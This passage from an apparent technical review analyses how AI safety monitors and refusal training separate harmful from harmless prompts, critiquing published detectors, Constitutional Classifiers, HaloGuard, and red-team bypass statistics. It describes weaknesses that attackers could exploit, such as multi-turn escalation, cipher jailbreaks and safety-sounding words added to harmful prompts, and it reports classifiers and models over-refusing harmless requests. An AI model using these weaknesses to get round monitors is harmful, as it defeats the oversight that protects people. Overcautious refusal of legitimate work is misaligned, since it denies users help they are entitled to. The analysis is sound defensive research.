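However, the figures do not fit Ganguly and colleagues' definition of FPR, which is the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. In a test with 250 safe prompts and 46 attacks, the Gaussian mixture version of T3 had a reported rate of 4.35%, which is two of the 46 attacks but not a whole number of the 250 safe prompts. On OR-Bench the same version's rate was 22.17%, which is 133 of the 600 toxic prompts but not a whole number of the 1,500 safe ones. The reported rate is almost certainly the share of harmful prompts that the detector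 misses at an FPR of 5%, when it lets 95% of safe prompts pass. Missing only 2% at that setting would still be excellent, but it would not show how T3 performs at the 1% FPR or lower that an operator might need.

The choice of test data is a bigger concern. In the main tests, the safe examples came from collections of chatbot instructions, and the harmful ones came from the benchmark being used. A detector that only recognised tweets would do very well on OffensEval, whose examples are tweets. If T3 relies on such differences in style, it should do worse when the harmful examples read like ordinary chatbot prompts, and it mostly does.

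| Harmful examples | AUROC | Harmful inputs missed at about 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (tweets) | 0.994 | 2.0% |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 0.958 | 17.3% |
| JailbreakBench (harmful requests) | 0.862 | 45.4% |
| BeaverTails (questions from safety testing) | 0.608 | 87.6% |
| XSTest (short, plain questions) | 0.580 | 87.6% |

AdvBench is the exception, perhaps because its instructions are unusually uniform in style. On XSTest, T3 barely beats guessing. A question like "how to kill a person" is short, grammatical and worded like many harmless questions, so a detector of unusual text has little basis for flagging it. The Gaussian mixture version does better on the last two sets, with AUROCs of 0.728 and 0.679, but it still misses about 80% of the harmful inputs in each.

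In the JailbreakBench row, T3's AUROC of 0.862 and the codebook's 0.618 come from different tests. The codebook had to separate harmful requests from harmless ones on the same topics, while T3 had to separate harmful requests from general instructions. T3's higher score is therefore not evidence that benign-only scoring beats harmful-only scoring.

Another test rewarded T3 for false alarms. WildGuardMix contains harmful and harmless prompts in both plain and adversarial form, but Ganguly and colleagues counted every adversarial prompt as harmful, even those the dataset labels harmless. Detectors therefore got credit for flagging unusual but harmless prompts, the typical fault of a benign-only score.

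T3's score also depends on what else is in the batch, because the ball B(y) extends to other inputs under test. Harmful prompts from one dataset tend to lie close together, so if they make up the whole batch, each ball is small and contains few or no safe prompts. That makes the whole batch look abnormal. In tests on four benchmarks, the reported rate was between 21% and 35% with only the two features that place each input among the stored safe prompts, and below 2% with all four features. Most of T3's advantage thus comes from the two features that depend on the batch. In a live service, an attack usually arrives among harmless messages, so the advantage could be much smaller.

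The fairest of these tests for a benign-only score is OR-Bench, where both classes come from the same benchmark. After training on 3,500 of its alarming but harmless prompts, T3 had an AUROC of 0.934 and missed about 25% of the toxic prompts at 5% FPR. This result is much better than the one on XSTest and suggests that a benign-only detector can handle hard benign inputs if its reference set contains many of them. Differences in style may still have helped T3 a little, because a language model produced the harmless prompts by rewriting toxic ones. When safe and harmful responses came from the same preference pairs, T3 did no better than guessing.

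### JailDAM with one class and with two

JailDAM scores image-and-text prompts with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. The network trains on harmless prompts only, and the score is simply its reconstruction error:

s(x) = e_b(x)

When Hua and colleagues added unfamiliar medical images and text-only instructions to the test set, JailDAM's precision, the share of flagged inputs that were harmful, fell from 0.949 to 0.569, while its TPR fell only from 97.6% to 94.5%. Part of the fall in precision comes from the larger number of harmless inputs, which produces more false alarms even if the FPR stays the same. AUROC does not depend on the proportions of the two classes, so the change in proportions cannot explain its fall from 0.91 to 0.71.

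JailDAM's original test was also too easy. Hua and colleagues used LLaVA, an open model that reads images and text, and scored each input by the Mahalanobis distance of its activations from those of 414 harmless examples. This simple benign-only score had an AUROC of 0.994 in the original setup, above JailDAM's 0.955. All the harmless examples came from one dataset, and in a plot their activations clustered well away from those of the attacks, so a detector could succeed by recognising the source, as with T3 and the tweets.

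To test the scoring rule itself, Hua and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on harmful prompts and used the difference between the two errors as the score:

s(x) = e_b(x) − e_h(x)

The revised detector uses two networks, one trained on harmless prompts and one on harmful prompts. An input scores high if the harmless-prompt network rebuilds it worse than the harmful-prompt network does. A medical image that neither network rebuilds well no longer scores high just for being unfamiliar. Both versions of the detector used embeddings from CLIP, a general-purpose model for images and text.

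The comparison of the two versions used a harder benchmark, with 900 harmful and 1,000 harmless test inputs. Two of its sources, XSTest and the text collection FigTxt, together supplied 550 harmful and 550 harmless inputs, so recognising an input's source helps much less in classifying it than in JailDAM's original test.

| Version | AUROC | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign-only | 0.789 | 70.6% | 27.1% |
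| Contrastive | 0.915 | 93.4% | 24.4% |

Hua and colleagues' test is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of scoring rules among the detectors here, and the contrastive version clearly beat the benign-only one. They added the harmful class because the benign-only version raised too many false alarms, but the main gain was in detecting harmful inputs. The contrastive version caught about 841 of them, up from 635, while false alarms fell only from about 271 to 244.

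Part of the improvement may be hidden because each version has its own threshold. An operator who accepted a TPR of 70.6% could raise the contrastive version's threshold and flag fewer harmless inputs. The higher AUROC suggests that this would work, but these figures don't show how many fewer would be flagged.

The choice of benign examples may be another reason for the false positive rate of 24.4%. The harmless training examples were general instructions and ordinary questions about images, not benign counterparts of the attacks. Comparison with general traffic does little to help a monitor recognize harmless inputs that resemble harmful ones, such as the 250 safe XSTest prompts in this test set. One would expect such a rate from a contrastive monitor with the wrong benign examples, but the pooled figure doesn't show whether those prompts caused it.

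The experiment also changes the amount of information as well as the scoring rule, because the contrastive version uses harmful examples that the benign-only version lacks. A harmful-only version that scores inputs by e_h alone would show whether the gain comes from the comparison or just from having examples of attacks.

### Contrastive scores on a model's own activations

Hua and colleagues propose two contrastive scores under the name "representational contrastive scoring". Both replace CLIP with the activations of the protected model. To choose a layer, they first use SGXSTest, a set of nearly identical pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, to find the layers where the two kinds are furthest apart. The best layers were in the middle of the network. The benign counterparts therefore help choose the layer, but the detector does not compare new inputs with them.

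The detector takes the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer. A small network then reduces them from about 4,000 numbers to 256. Its training loss pulls examples from the same dataset together, pushes examples from different datasets apart, and separates the average harmful example from the average harmless one.

The Mahalanobis version, MCD, fits a separate Gaussian to each training dataset. With z for the reduced activations and D_d(z) for the Mahalanobis distance to dataset d, the score is

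s(x) = min over harmless datasets of D_d(z) − min over harmful datasets of D_d(z)

The nearest-neighbour version, KCD, makes no assumption about the shape of the data. It scales z to length 1 and computes

s(x) = ‖z − z_b‖ − ‖z − z_h‖

where z_b is the 50th nearest harmless training example and z_h the 50th nearest harmful one. Using the 50th rather than the nearest makes the score less sensitive to a stray or mislabelled example. The codebook detector has no such protection, since one badly chosen entry can flag everything around it.

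The researchers trained on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless examples. For attacks from the JailbreakV-28K collection, they trained on two families and tested on a third. The table shows averages over 20 runs for the two new scores on LLaVA and for a simple classifier on embeddings from FLAVA, another general-purpose image-and-text model.

| Detector | AUROC | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic classifier on FLAVA embeddings | 0.617 | 37.6% | 18.0% |
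| KCD on LLaVA activations | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| MCD on LLaVA activations | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |

The logistic classifier had examples of both classes but did worse than the benign-only JailDAM, whose AUROC on the same test was 0.789. Access to a benign class therefore does not guarantee a good detector. The quality of the representation can matter more than the scoring rule. Replacing the last token's activations with an average over all tokens lowered KCD's AUROC from 0.977 to 0.727, a drop about twice as large as the difference between the two versions of JailDAM. Averaging presumably dilutes the signal with tokens unrelated to harm.

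The trained reduction to 256 numbers also helped, but less consistently. It raised MCD's AUROC from 0.950 to 0.986 on LLaVA and from 0.810 to 0.950 on InternVL3, another open model. Like Qiu and Li's gains from contrastive training, this improvement came from changing the representation while the run-time rule stayed the same.

The false-positive rates are still far too high for a monitor that blocks requests. On a third model, Qwen2.5-VL, MCD flagged about 24% of harmless inputs despite an AUROC of 0.981. The researchers had set the thresholds on held-out training data, which evidently did not suit the new sources in the test set. KCD's false-positive rate on LLaVA had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points between runs. The researchers attributed this to training a network with around a million parameters on only 2,000 examples.

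Hua and colleagues argue that an operator could set a stricter threshold, for an FPR below 1%, and still catch most attacks because the AUROC is high. But a high AUROC doesn't guarantee this. Suppose that 1.4% of harmless inputs score above every harmful input and the rest score below all of them. The AUROC is then 0.986, the same as MCD's, but at an FPR of 1% the detector catches no attacks. Real scores are unlikely to be arranged this badly, but only a direct measurement of TPR at 1% FPR would show whether MCD still catches most attacks there.

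MCD and KCD also failed to detect the attack in SafeMTData, which was unlike those in training, when they had no examples of it. SafeMTData's conversations begin with innocent-looking requests and gradually become more harmful. With five to ten examples, detection improved sharply, and performance on the original data held up. A contrastive score is likely to miss a new attack that lies nearer to harmless examples than to known attacks.

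The quick recovery is useful to an operator who has already discovered an attack. However, a handful of conversations from one dataset may also lead the detector to recognise that dataset's style. The obvious next step is to test the updated detector on harmless conversations that develop over several turns in the same way, such as a chemistry student's increasingly specific questions.

### Prototypes against a linear classifier

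JDPI, Qiu and Li's prototype detector, is contrastive in the same sense as KCD but stores much less. It keeps 4 to 12 prototypes for each class, so a new input needs at most 24 comparisons. Qiu and Li compare JDPI with a linear classifier that uses the same embedding. Both methods learn from harmful and harmless examples, so the experiment compares two ways of using the same contrast, not absolute scoring with contrastive scoring.

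On data from the training source, the two perform about equally well. The more interesting test is what happens on other data. Qiu and Li trained both methods on each of four datasets and tested them on the other three, which gives 12 transfers. The averages were:

| | Linear classifier | JDPI |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.764 | 0.769 |
| Accuracy | 70.3% | 71.9% |
| FPR | 47.3% | 32.6% |
| Harmful inputs missed | 16.7% | 26.1% |

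JDPI raises fewer false alarms than the classifier but misses more harm. Their AUROCs are almost equal, so the two methods rank inputs about equally well on average, and most of the difference probably comes from where their thresholds fall on unfamiliar data. A stricter threshold for the classifier might give a similar result.

Nearly three quarters of the total reduction in false alarms also comes from the three transfers that train on TomGibbs, a small collection of jailbreaks that disguise words with a substitution cipher and spread their instructions over several turns. The classifier trained on TomGibbs flagged between 72% and 91% of harmless inputs in the other three datasets, while JDPI flagged between 35% and 42%. Two of the 12 transfers use test prompts that also appear in the source data, though leaving them out slightly increases JDPI's advantage in accuracy.

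For someone building a monitor, a change of dataset matters more than the choice between the two methods. Both methods had AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.99 on the three large datasets when trained and tested on the same source, but the average was below 0.77 when they were tested on a different one. Both performed worse when the harmless inputs changed, even though their references included harmless examples.

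In an experiment closer to the question of absolute scoring, Qiu and Li followed the initial contrastive training with further training to separate different kinds of harmful prompt from each other. This made detection worse because it weakened the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts. It should have helped if detection depended mainly on a detailed picture of harm. On WildGuardMix, the silhouette score of the harmful clusters, a measure of how distinct clusters are with a maximum of 1, rose from 0.22 to 0.89, but the score between harmful and harmless prompts fell from 0.91 to 0.47. JDPI's AUROC fell from 0.986 to 0.961 on WildGuardMix and from 0.877 to 0.833 on BeaverTails. The linear classifier's AUROC fell less, by about 0.01 on each dataset.

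TomGibbs also provides a direct test on hard benign inputs. Its harmless conversations include 168 that are completely benign and 160 "semi-benign" ones, which use harmful or toxic words for a harmless purpose. Qiu and Li replayed the conversations turn by turn and counted a false alarm if the detector flagged a harmless conversation at any point.

| JDPI's input at each turn | Benign conversations flagged | Semi-benign conversations flagged |
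|---|---|---|
| Current message only | 28.6% | 75.0% |
| All user messages so far | 0% | 45.0% |

The linear classifier flagged every conversation, harmful or not, because its threshold came from tests on complete prompts and didn't suit partial conversations. This result is therefore weak evidence about linear classifiers in general. With the embedding from one training round earlier, the classifier flagged 30.5% of harmless conversations and missed 1.9% of harmful ones, both lower error rates than JDPI's.

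Giving JDPI the earlier messages removed all its false alarms on the completely benign conversations and many on the semi-benign ones, but it still flagged 72 of the 160 conversations that resembled an attack only in their vocabulary. The dataset labels such conversations as benign, so JDPI's harmless class included harder examples. But each harmless prototype is the average of a cluster, so an unusual benign conversation with alarming words can still lie closer to the centre of a harmful cluster.

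## Training a content classifier: which benign examples to include

A content classifier is a language model further trained to label text as harmful or harmless. Any contrast between the two has to come from its training data, because it stores no examples to measure distances from. If developers choose the benign examples badly, the classifier can make the same errors as a score based only on harmful examples, even though it was trained on both classes.

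### Four kinds of harmless example

The training set for a classifier that detects requests for help with arson, for example, can include four kinds of benign text, each meant to remove a different error.

| Kind of example | Illustration | Error it should remove |
|---|---|---|
| General traffic | A request for a soup recipe | Flagging ordinary messages for an odd format, an angry tone or an unfamiliar language |
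| Harmless text on the dangerous topic | A question about how forest fires spread | Treating the topic itself as harmful |
| Benign counterpart | A trainee investigator's question about the traces an accelerant leaves | Treating the vocabulary of arson as proof of intent |
| Past false alarm | A harmless message that the previous version flagged | Errors that nobody foresaw |

General traffic matters because a classifier learns any feature that separates the harmful examples from the benign ones, including features unrelated to harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI on its open classifiers, describes an early design in which the developers translated only the harmful prompts into other languages. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. But adding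 too much harmless text causes the opposite error. When translated harmless prompts grew to about 66% of the data, the classifier caught fewer harmful prompts in English.

Benign counterparts are the hardest benign examples to label correctly, because a request that closely resembles a harmful one may really be harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first such monitor, which was trained without one source of data for this reason. A language model had generated both attacks and supposedly harmless requests, and the harmless ones came so close to the forbidden categories that they made the data noisier. Similar data had improved an earlier prototype, so close counterparts can probably help if the labels are right.

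Past false alarms are most useful for showing what the training set lacks. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues found kinds of harmless request that a classifier refused too often, added examples of them to the training data and retrained it, which reduced false positives. This corrects a whole category of error, whereas adding only the flagged messages might correct little beyond those messages. Someone still has to check each flagged message first, because some will be real attacks, and a classifier trained on attacks labelled harmless will learn to let them through.

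### Writing down what is harmless

Sharma and colleagues generate most of their training data from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifier should block and what it should allow. In the version for chemical weapons, the harmful list covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the most dangerous chemicals. The harmless list covers everyday and school chemistry, as well as both harmful and harmless requests that have nothing to do with chemistry.

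The second group includes phishing and forged identity papers, which are labelled "harmless" because this classifier covers only chemical weapons. Without such examples, it might learn to detect bad intentions in general. Sharma and colleagues saw signs of that problem when they compared starting points for training. A model with general safety training made a worse classifier than one without it, probably because it had already learned a broader concept of harm.

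The third group contains a few harmless examples that share wording with harmful ones. The harmful list includes purifying chemicals, concentrating them and scaling up their production. The harmless list includes purifying natural gas, concentrating better at work and scaling up agricultural production. These entries resemble the pairs in XSTest, which share words but not a subject.

A language model without safety training then writes requests for every item on both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. A second model removes any refusals. The researchers create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add a fixed pool of ordinary harmless prompts and responses collected from contractors, not users. They use this data to train one classifier that reads prompts and another that reads the response as the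 model writes it.

Sharma and colleagues measured what the harmless list contributes by retraining the classifiers without the data generated from it, while keeping the fixed pool. The version with the list was more than 40% better at catching attacks. The harmless examples help by allowing a lower threshold. The researchers chose the threshold that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives below set limits on WildChat and on OR-Bench, whose prompts sound alarming but are harmless. A classifier that gives such prompts high scores needs a high threshold to stay within the limits, so it misses more attacks.

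Removing any one of the three groups also made the classifiers worse, especially the classifier that reads responses, but no single group mattered most for both. This is good evidence that a pool of general harmless text is not enough. It is weak evidence about matched counterparts, because the list is mostly everyday subjects with only a few close matches.

The finished classifiers blocked very different shares of harmless inputs depending on the source.

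| Harmless inputs | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai | 0.38% |
| School and college chemistry questions (MMLU) | 1.5% |
| WildChat conversations about chemistry | 3.4% |
| Expert-level chemistry questions (GPQA) | 26% |

The figures for the two sets of conversations count only refusals that the classifiers added to the model's own. A chemist asking advanced questions would have been refused far more often than the 0.38% suggests. One possible reason is that the harmless list describes mainly everyday and school chemistry, so the training data contained few questions like an expert's. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the classifier may also not have understood the questions well enough. Larger classifiers did flag fewer chemistry questions while catching the same share of attacks. Adding expert-level harmless chemistry to the list and retraining would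 show how much of the problem better data could solve.

### From 0.38% to 0.05% of production traffic

The final system that Cunningham and colleagues describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, with its refusal rate of 0.05%, has a linear probe as its first stage. The probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it writes. If the probe's score stays below a threshold, the answer continues. If it rises above the threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a version of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 that reads the prompt and the response together. The system then combines the two scores:

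z = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

Here each z is a raw score, before σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. If the combined score is too high, the system refuses. Including the probe in the final decision helps because the probe makes different errors from a classifier that reads text. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, but these false positives matter less in a first stage.

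Cunningham and colleagues tested this system on live traffic in December 2025 without letting it block anything. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, presents the result as an 87% drop from the first system's 0.38%. The paper also gives figures for the steps in between, which point to a different source for the drop.

| System | Refusals on production traffic | Relative compute cost | Serious bypasses found |
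|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade of text classifiers | 0.036% | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Final system with a probe | 0.050% | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 |

When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design, with separate classifiers for prompts and responses, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. About 93% of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% therefore came before they added context, the cascade or the probe. One likely cause is the threshold, which they set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, while Sharma and colleagues had allowed up to 5% of those with a single message. The 0.38% figure also comes from different traffic and rests on only about 19 refusals in 5,000 conversations. The two systems also looked for different content, since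 the later one covers biological, nuclear and radiological weapons as well as chemical ones.

Better benign data may also have contributed, but no experiment in the paper varies it. Cunningham and colleagues list two improvements to the training data as future work: examples closer to real traffic, and examples that teach the classifier exactly where the boundary lies.

When the classifier judged each response in the context of its conversation, refusals fell from 0.073% to 0.038%. Context may explain much of this drop, but the new design also used a single classifier, which has fewer chances to misfire than two. The cascade mainly saved compute, partly through a newer, more efficient second-stage classifier, and left refusals almost unchanged. Adding the probe cut compute by a further factor of about eight, while refusals rose slightly. Differences this small could also reflect changes in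 traffic, since the researchers measured each system at a different time.

The 0.05% figure includes all refusals, although Anthropic's summary describes it as the rate for harmless requests. Some of the refused requests were presumably harmful, so the false positive rate is probably a little lower.

A cascade can also supply training data. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system refuses 0.05% of all traffic, so more than 99% of the exchanges that reach the second stage go through. Most of these are presumably harmless exchanges that the probe flagged. A developer with permission to use this traffic could collect hard benign inputs from it far more efficiently than from a random sample.

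The first stage also determines which benign examples the second stage needs. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's system for biology begins with a fast classifier that checks only whether the content concerns biology. Training the second stage on unrelated benign content, such as soup recipes, would therefore help very little.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get past the final system. They found one serious bypass, which Cunningham and colleagues define as an attack that gets answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. No attack succeeded on all eight questions, so none was universal. One serious bypass in 198,000 attempts is the lowest rate of the four systems, but it is weak evidence for an improvement. If the final system were as easy to bypass as the rebuilt first-generation one,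 testers would find about 3.7 serious bypasses on average in that many attempts, and at most one about 12% of the time. With the bypass rate of the text-only cascade, they would find at most one about 48% of the time. How much the absence of a universal attack shows also depends on how thoroughly testers searched for one. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal attacks on the text-only cascade, with considerable effort and automated tools.

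Anthropic's later safeguards cover more subjects, so the 0.05% doesn't apply to them. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 compares models instead of giving a rate. Fable 5.1's classifiers cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's. Anthropic also changed the boundary between harmful and benign use by allowing all users to search source code for vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1. After such a change, developers have to relabel some of their harmful training examples as benign.

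Outside testers noticed how strict the earlier model was. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because its classifiers made it refuse some test prompts or fall back to an older model. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. A low refusal rate on ordinary traffic would not have predicted this result.

### A benign mirror for every kind of harm

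HaloGuard 1.0, which Astroware AI released in July 2026, uses benign counterparts much more systematically. It reads only prompts and comes in 0.8-billion- and 4-billion-parameter versions. Its developers also start from a written constitution, but they divide it into 2,940 narrow subcategories. For every harmful subcategory, they write a benign "mirror" and generate matching prompts from the pair.

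The harmless prompt in each pair stays on the topic of the harmful one, keeps its alarming vocabulary where possible, and replaces the harmful purpose with a legitimate one. For arson, the counterpart might be a question about fire investigation that uses the words "accelerant" and "ignition point". The legitimate purpose comes from a fixed set of nine, including law, history, journalism and forensic work. Narrow subcategories make this pairing possible, because a category as broad as "violence" has no single harmless counterpart.

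The full dataset contains about 1.26 million prompts. Harmful prompts make up 35% of it, harmless prompts near a particular boundary 48%, and general harmless prompts 17%. The developers keep the two harmless groups separate because prompts near a boundary should prevent false alarms on sensitive topics, while general prompts should prevent them on everyday requests.

The developers also keep each harmful prompt, its counterpart and all their translations together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the harmful prompt could be in the training set and its counterpart in the test set, and the test score would partly reflect memorization of the topic. Any dataset built from pairs needs the same precaution.

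The two prompts in a pair can differ in more than intent, which is one weakness of the method. The instructions for each benign mirror name four to six real statutes, court cases, agencies or incidents, and they rule out practical detail. If harmless prompts mention laws and agencies more often than harmful ones do, the classifier may learn to treat such words as a sign of safety, and an attacker could add them to harmful prompts. Ren and colleagues' classifier failed in a similar way when it learned to recognise the scrambling in its training data. HaloGuard's developers try to prevent this by generating both prompts together in the style of a real user's message and applying the same role-play frames and formatting to both.

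On seven public benchmarks, the smaller version reached an average F1 of 90.9, compared with 87.0 for the best competing open classifier tested. F1 combines precision with the true-positive rate and reaches 100 only when both are perfect. The smaller version had an average FPR of 4.3% and missed 9.5% of harmful prompts. For the larger version, the report gives an average F1 of about 92 but two different FPRs, 3.5% and 4.7%, so it is unclear whether the extra size reduced false alarms.

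None of the main results compares HaloGuard with the same classifier trained without the mirrors, so they don't show whether the pairs caused the gain. The newer base model, the very large dataset and the separate threshold for each type of harm could also have contributed. The developers also modelled the style of their prompts partly on the training portions of WildGuard, Aegis and ToxicChat, and four of the seven benchmarks come from these families. HaloGuard's largest gains over the best rival were on two of those four, ToxicChat (7.9 points) and WildGuard (7.0 points), but it scored below several rivals on the original Aegis.

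HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 of the classifier's apparent errors against their own constitution. They concluded that 77% of the supposedly missed harmful prompts were harmless and had been mislabelled by the benchmarks. They attributed only 3% of the false alarms to labelling mistakes, so nearly all of the false alarms were real errors even by the developers' own standard.

False alarm rates also varied greatly between test sets. In a separate multilingual test, the smaller version flagged 22.1% of harmless prompts in English, 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages and 68.5% in Indic ones. Harmless prompts make up about 71% of its training data in Indic languages, compared with 55% in English, so a larger share of harmless text did not prevent the problem. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the problem to having too few examples near the boundary between harmful and harmless in those languages,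 especially harmful ones. If that is right, a classifier needs good harmful examples to avoid false alarms, much as Sharma and colleagues' classifiers needed good harmless examples to catch attacks.

### Edited pairs before safety monitors

The idea of training on matched pairs comes from earlier work on text classification. As *HaloGuard 1.0* recounts, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) revised texts just enough to reverse the correct label, for instance turning a positive review into a negative one. Researchers call the result counterfactually augmented data. Classifiers trained on the original texts failed on the revised ones, and vice versa. For a safety monitor, this suggests that counterparts should supplement ordinary examples rather than replace them.

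Gardner and colleagues (2020) applied the same kind of edit to test data, making small changes that altered the correct label, and called the resulting groups contrast sets. The pairs in XSTest work the same way. A developer who trains and tests on edited pairs should write the two sets separately. Otherwise, a classifier could pass the test by recognising the habits of whoever edited the training data.

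Edited pairs can also increase false positives. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen and colleagues (2022) tested sexism and hate speech classifiers on harmless sentences containing gendered words or the names of social groups. Classifiers trained on edited pairs flagged more of these sentences than classifiers trained on the original texts alone. A likely reason is that the easiest way to make a hateful sentence harmless is to remove or replace the word for the group it attacks. The word then appears mainly in the hateful half of the pairs, and the classifier learns to treat it as a sign of hate. Using several kinds of edit reduced the problem.

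Whether a benign counterpart helps depends on what its author changes. Pairing "how to kill a person" with "how to help a person" would strengthen the classifier's association between the word "kill" and harm. HaloGuard's rule that the counterpart should keep the alarming vocabulary protects against this.

### Better data or a more capable model

Another explanation for good classifiers is that they understand language better, and the design of the training data matters much less. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, argues this using BELLS, a benchmark for monitors. In early 2025, the centre's researchers compared specialised products with general language models given only a short instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or benign. The benchmark has 990 plainly worded prompts, divided equally into benign, borderline and harmful, and more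 than 5,000 versions rewritten as jailbreaks. The general models scored higher than all the specialised products.

Two of those products, however, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, look mainly for jailbreaks, which helps explain why they missed all the plainly worded harmful prompts in some categories. The researchers argue that a realistic filter has to handle both kinds of prompt. This is a fair criticism of the products, but it doesn't show that specialised training is a poor method. The researchers could not test Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers because they were not publicly available.

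One failure they found even supports careful data design. Some products flagged anything written in a known jailbreak template, including a request for a hot chocolate recipe. One would expect this if the products' training data contained such templates only in harmful examples, and it resembles HaloGuard's early trouble with Chinese.

The BELLS score also leaves out the inputs that would best test a classifier's benign training data. Half of the score depends on false positives, measured only on plainly worded benign prompts. The researchers excluded borderline prompts and harmless requests in jailbreak templates as too ambiguous. The general models' higher scores therefore do not show that these models handle hard benign inputs well.

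Other comparisons favour specialised training. Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers, built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, against the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to do the same job. Even when Sonnet received 32 worked examples, the trained classifiers caught more attacks, refused less ordinary traffic and were cheaper to run. In the HaloGuard comparison, increasing the size of the Qwen3Guard classifier from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised its F1 by only 1.5 points. The 0.8-billion-parameter version of HaloGuard scored 4.7 points higher than the largest Qwen3Guard, although HaloGuard's newer base model may explain part of the difference.

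Neither result rules out a role for general ability, and Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers caught more attacks when trained on the same data. Better training examples and a more capable model probably correct different errors. A small model can learn from a few well-chosen examples that "purification" is often harmless. But recognising that an advanced chemistry question is harmless may require understanding the chemistry, so a more capable classifier is likely to help more in that case than another thousand benign examples about household cleaners.

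## Training a model to refuse without refusing harmless look-alikes

Refusal training fine-tunes a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, usually alongside harmless requests paired with answers. The model has to sort requests before it answers them, so it contains an implicit classifier. If the training data include too few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, this classifier makes the same mistakes as a harmful-only score.

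### The classifier inside the model

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, measure a model's tendency to refuse by adding up the probabilities it assigns to a list S of stock refusals, such as "I cannot" and "My apologies":

P_refuse(x) = Σ P(y | x), summed over all y in S

This works like a monitor's score for the prompt x. Lu and colleagues base their analysis on the first token of the response because earlier research found that it largely determines whether the model refuses.

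The operator of a separate monitor can change its threshold at any time, but a model's tendency to refuse is spread through its weights, so changing it usually takes more training or a different system prompt. *The Safety Operator* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2026) measured how a one-sentence instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless affected Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google. The instruction reduced the model's compliance with harmful requests from 26.5% to 13.8%, but increased its refusals of harmless ones from 11.6% to 19.6%. Lowering a monitor's threshold similarly catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones.

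### Harmful examples without matched harmless ones

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested what a model learns from harmful examples alone in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training prompt without the harmful part. For instance, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open the cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". GPT-4o also wrote looser paraphrases, such as a question about safely obtaining documents from an office. The table shows how often a version of Llama 3 that started without safety training refused these harmless prompts before and after refusal training.

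| Training | Harmless twins refused | Loosest paraphrases refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Harmful examples only | 100% | 96.4% |
| Harmless examples given 80% of the weight | 71.4% | 45.4% |

The model had learned to refuse the topic and phrasing of the harmful prompts, including the parts that had nothing to do with harm.

Xue and colleagues then compared two sets of harmless training data, one of about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset and one of 248 examples built from the harmless twins. The smaller set was much better at reducing needless refusals, which fell from 96% to 1% on grade-school mathematics problems, from 96% to 56% on JailbreakBench's harmless requests and from almost 100% to 59% on OR-Bench's hard prompts. However, it also weakened safety, with the attack success rate on one benchmark of harmful requests rising from 1.4% to 8.0%.

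The size of this advantage may be partly due to a poor baseline. The baseline model's training was unusual, since it refused 96% of school mathematics even after training on 22,000 ordinary instructions. Lu and colleagues trained three models on a similar mixture of 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 harmful prompts, and those models still answered between 34% and 94% of the look-alikes in five benchmarks.

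Refusals can also spread beyond the topic of the training data. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained the open model Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, using no harmless examples. Its average share of unsafe responses on three general safety benchmarks fell from 26% to 0.1%, but its refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts rose from 2% to 74%.

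### Why refusals spread, and contrastive refinement

Lu and colleagues tracked refusal probabilities during training for a harmful prompt, a harmless look-alike and an ordinary question about hurricanes. The probabilities for the first two rose and fell together. Even for the hurricane question, the probability reached about 10% in the early and middle stages, although the model still answered normally.

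A simplified version of their explanation uses a single refusal score s(x), which depends on the model's parameters. A training step that teaches the model to refuse a harmful prompt x moves the parameters in the direction of the gradient ∇s(x), the direction that raises s(x) fastest. For another prompt x′, the score changes by approximately

Δs(x′) ≈ η·c·∇s(x′)·∇s(x)

where η is the learning rate and c is a positive number that shrinks as the model learns to refuse x. If the inner product of the two gradients is large and positive, learning to refuse x also raises the refusal score of x′. The label of x′ plays no part in this step.

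In the full version, z(x) holds the scores of every possible first token, and the inner products form a matrix:

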